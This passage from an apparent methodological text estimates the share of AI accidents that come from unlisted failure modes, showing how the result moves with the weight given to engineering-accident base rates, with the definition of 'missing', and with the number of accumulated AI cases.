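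The same accidents give an estimate of 33% or 71%, depending on how much weight the analyst chooses to give them. Full weight gives the narrowest interval, but the estimate looks precise only because full weight assumes that chemical plants and AI models are interchangeable.

If the true share for AI were 30%, at least four of five accidents would come from unlisted modes only about 3% of the time. This is some reason to reduce the weight, but it doesn't show whether to use a half or a tenth. The five accidents might also have become public because they were surprising. The choice of weight therefore rests mainly on a judgement about how similar an AI system is to the systems behind the base rate, and can reasonably differ between AI systems. A driverless taxi on fixed routes deserves a higher weight than a general-purpose model with access to the internet.

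The definition of "missing" matters more as engineering accidents are given less weight. Of the three real AI accidents coded earlier, none was missing if a broad entry is enough, and all three were if the list had to contain the particular chain of events. Using those counts instead of 4 out of 5, the estimate is 30% if a broad entry is enough and 32% if the particular chain is required, at full weight. The corresponding estimates are 27% and 47% at one-tenth weight, and 20% and 80% at zero weight. The agreement at full weight is misleading, because a coder who changed the definition for AI would also have to change it for the 100 engineering accidents, which would change the count of 30 missing.

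*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) treats such a probability as an assessor's belief given the available knowledge, and recommends telling decision-makers separately how strong that knowledge is. Anyone who publishes the 47% should therefore also publish the one-tenth weight and the reasons for it.

The choice of weight would matter less as more AI accidents with usable documents accumulated. If 80 of 100 AI accidents came from unlisted failure modes, the estimate would be 55% with the engineering cases at full weight and 75% with them at one tenth. If 800 of 1,000 did, the estimates would be 75% and 79%.
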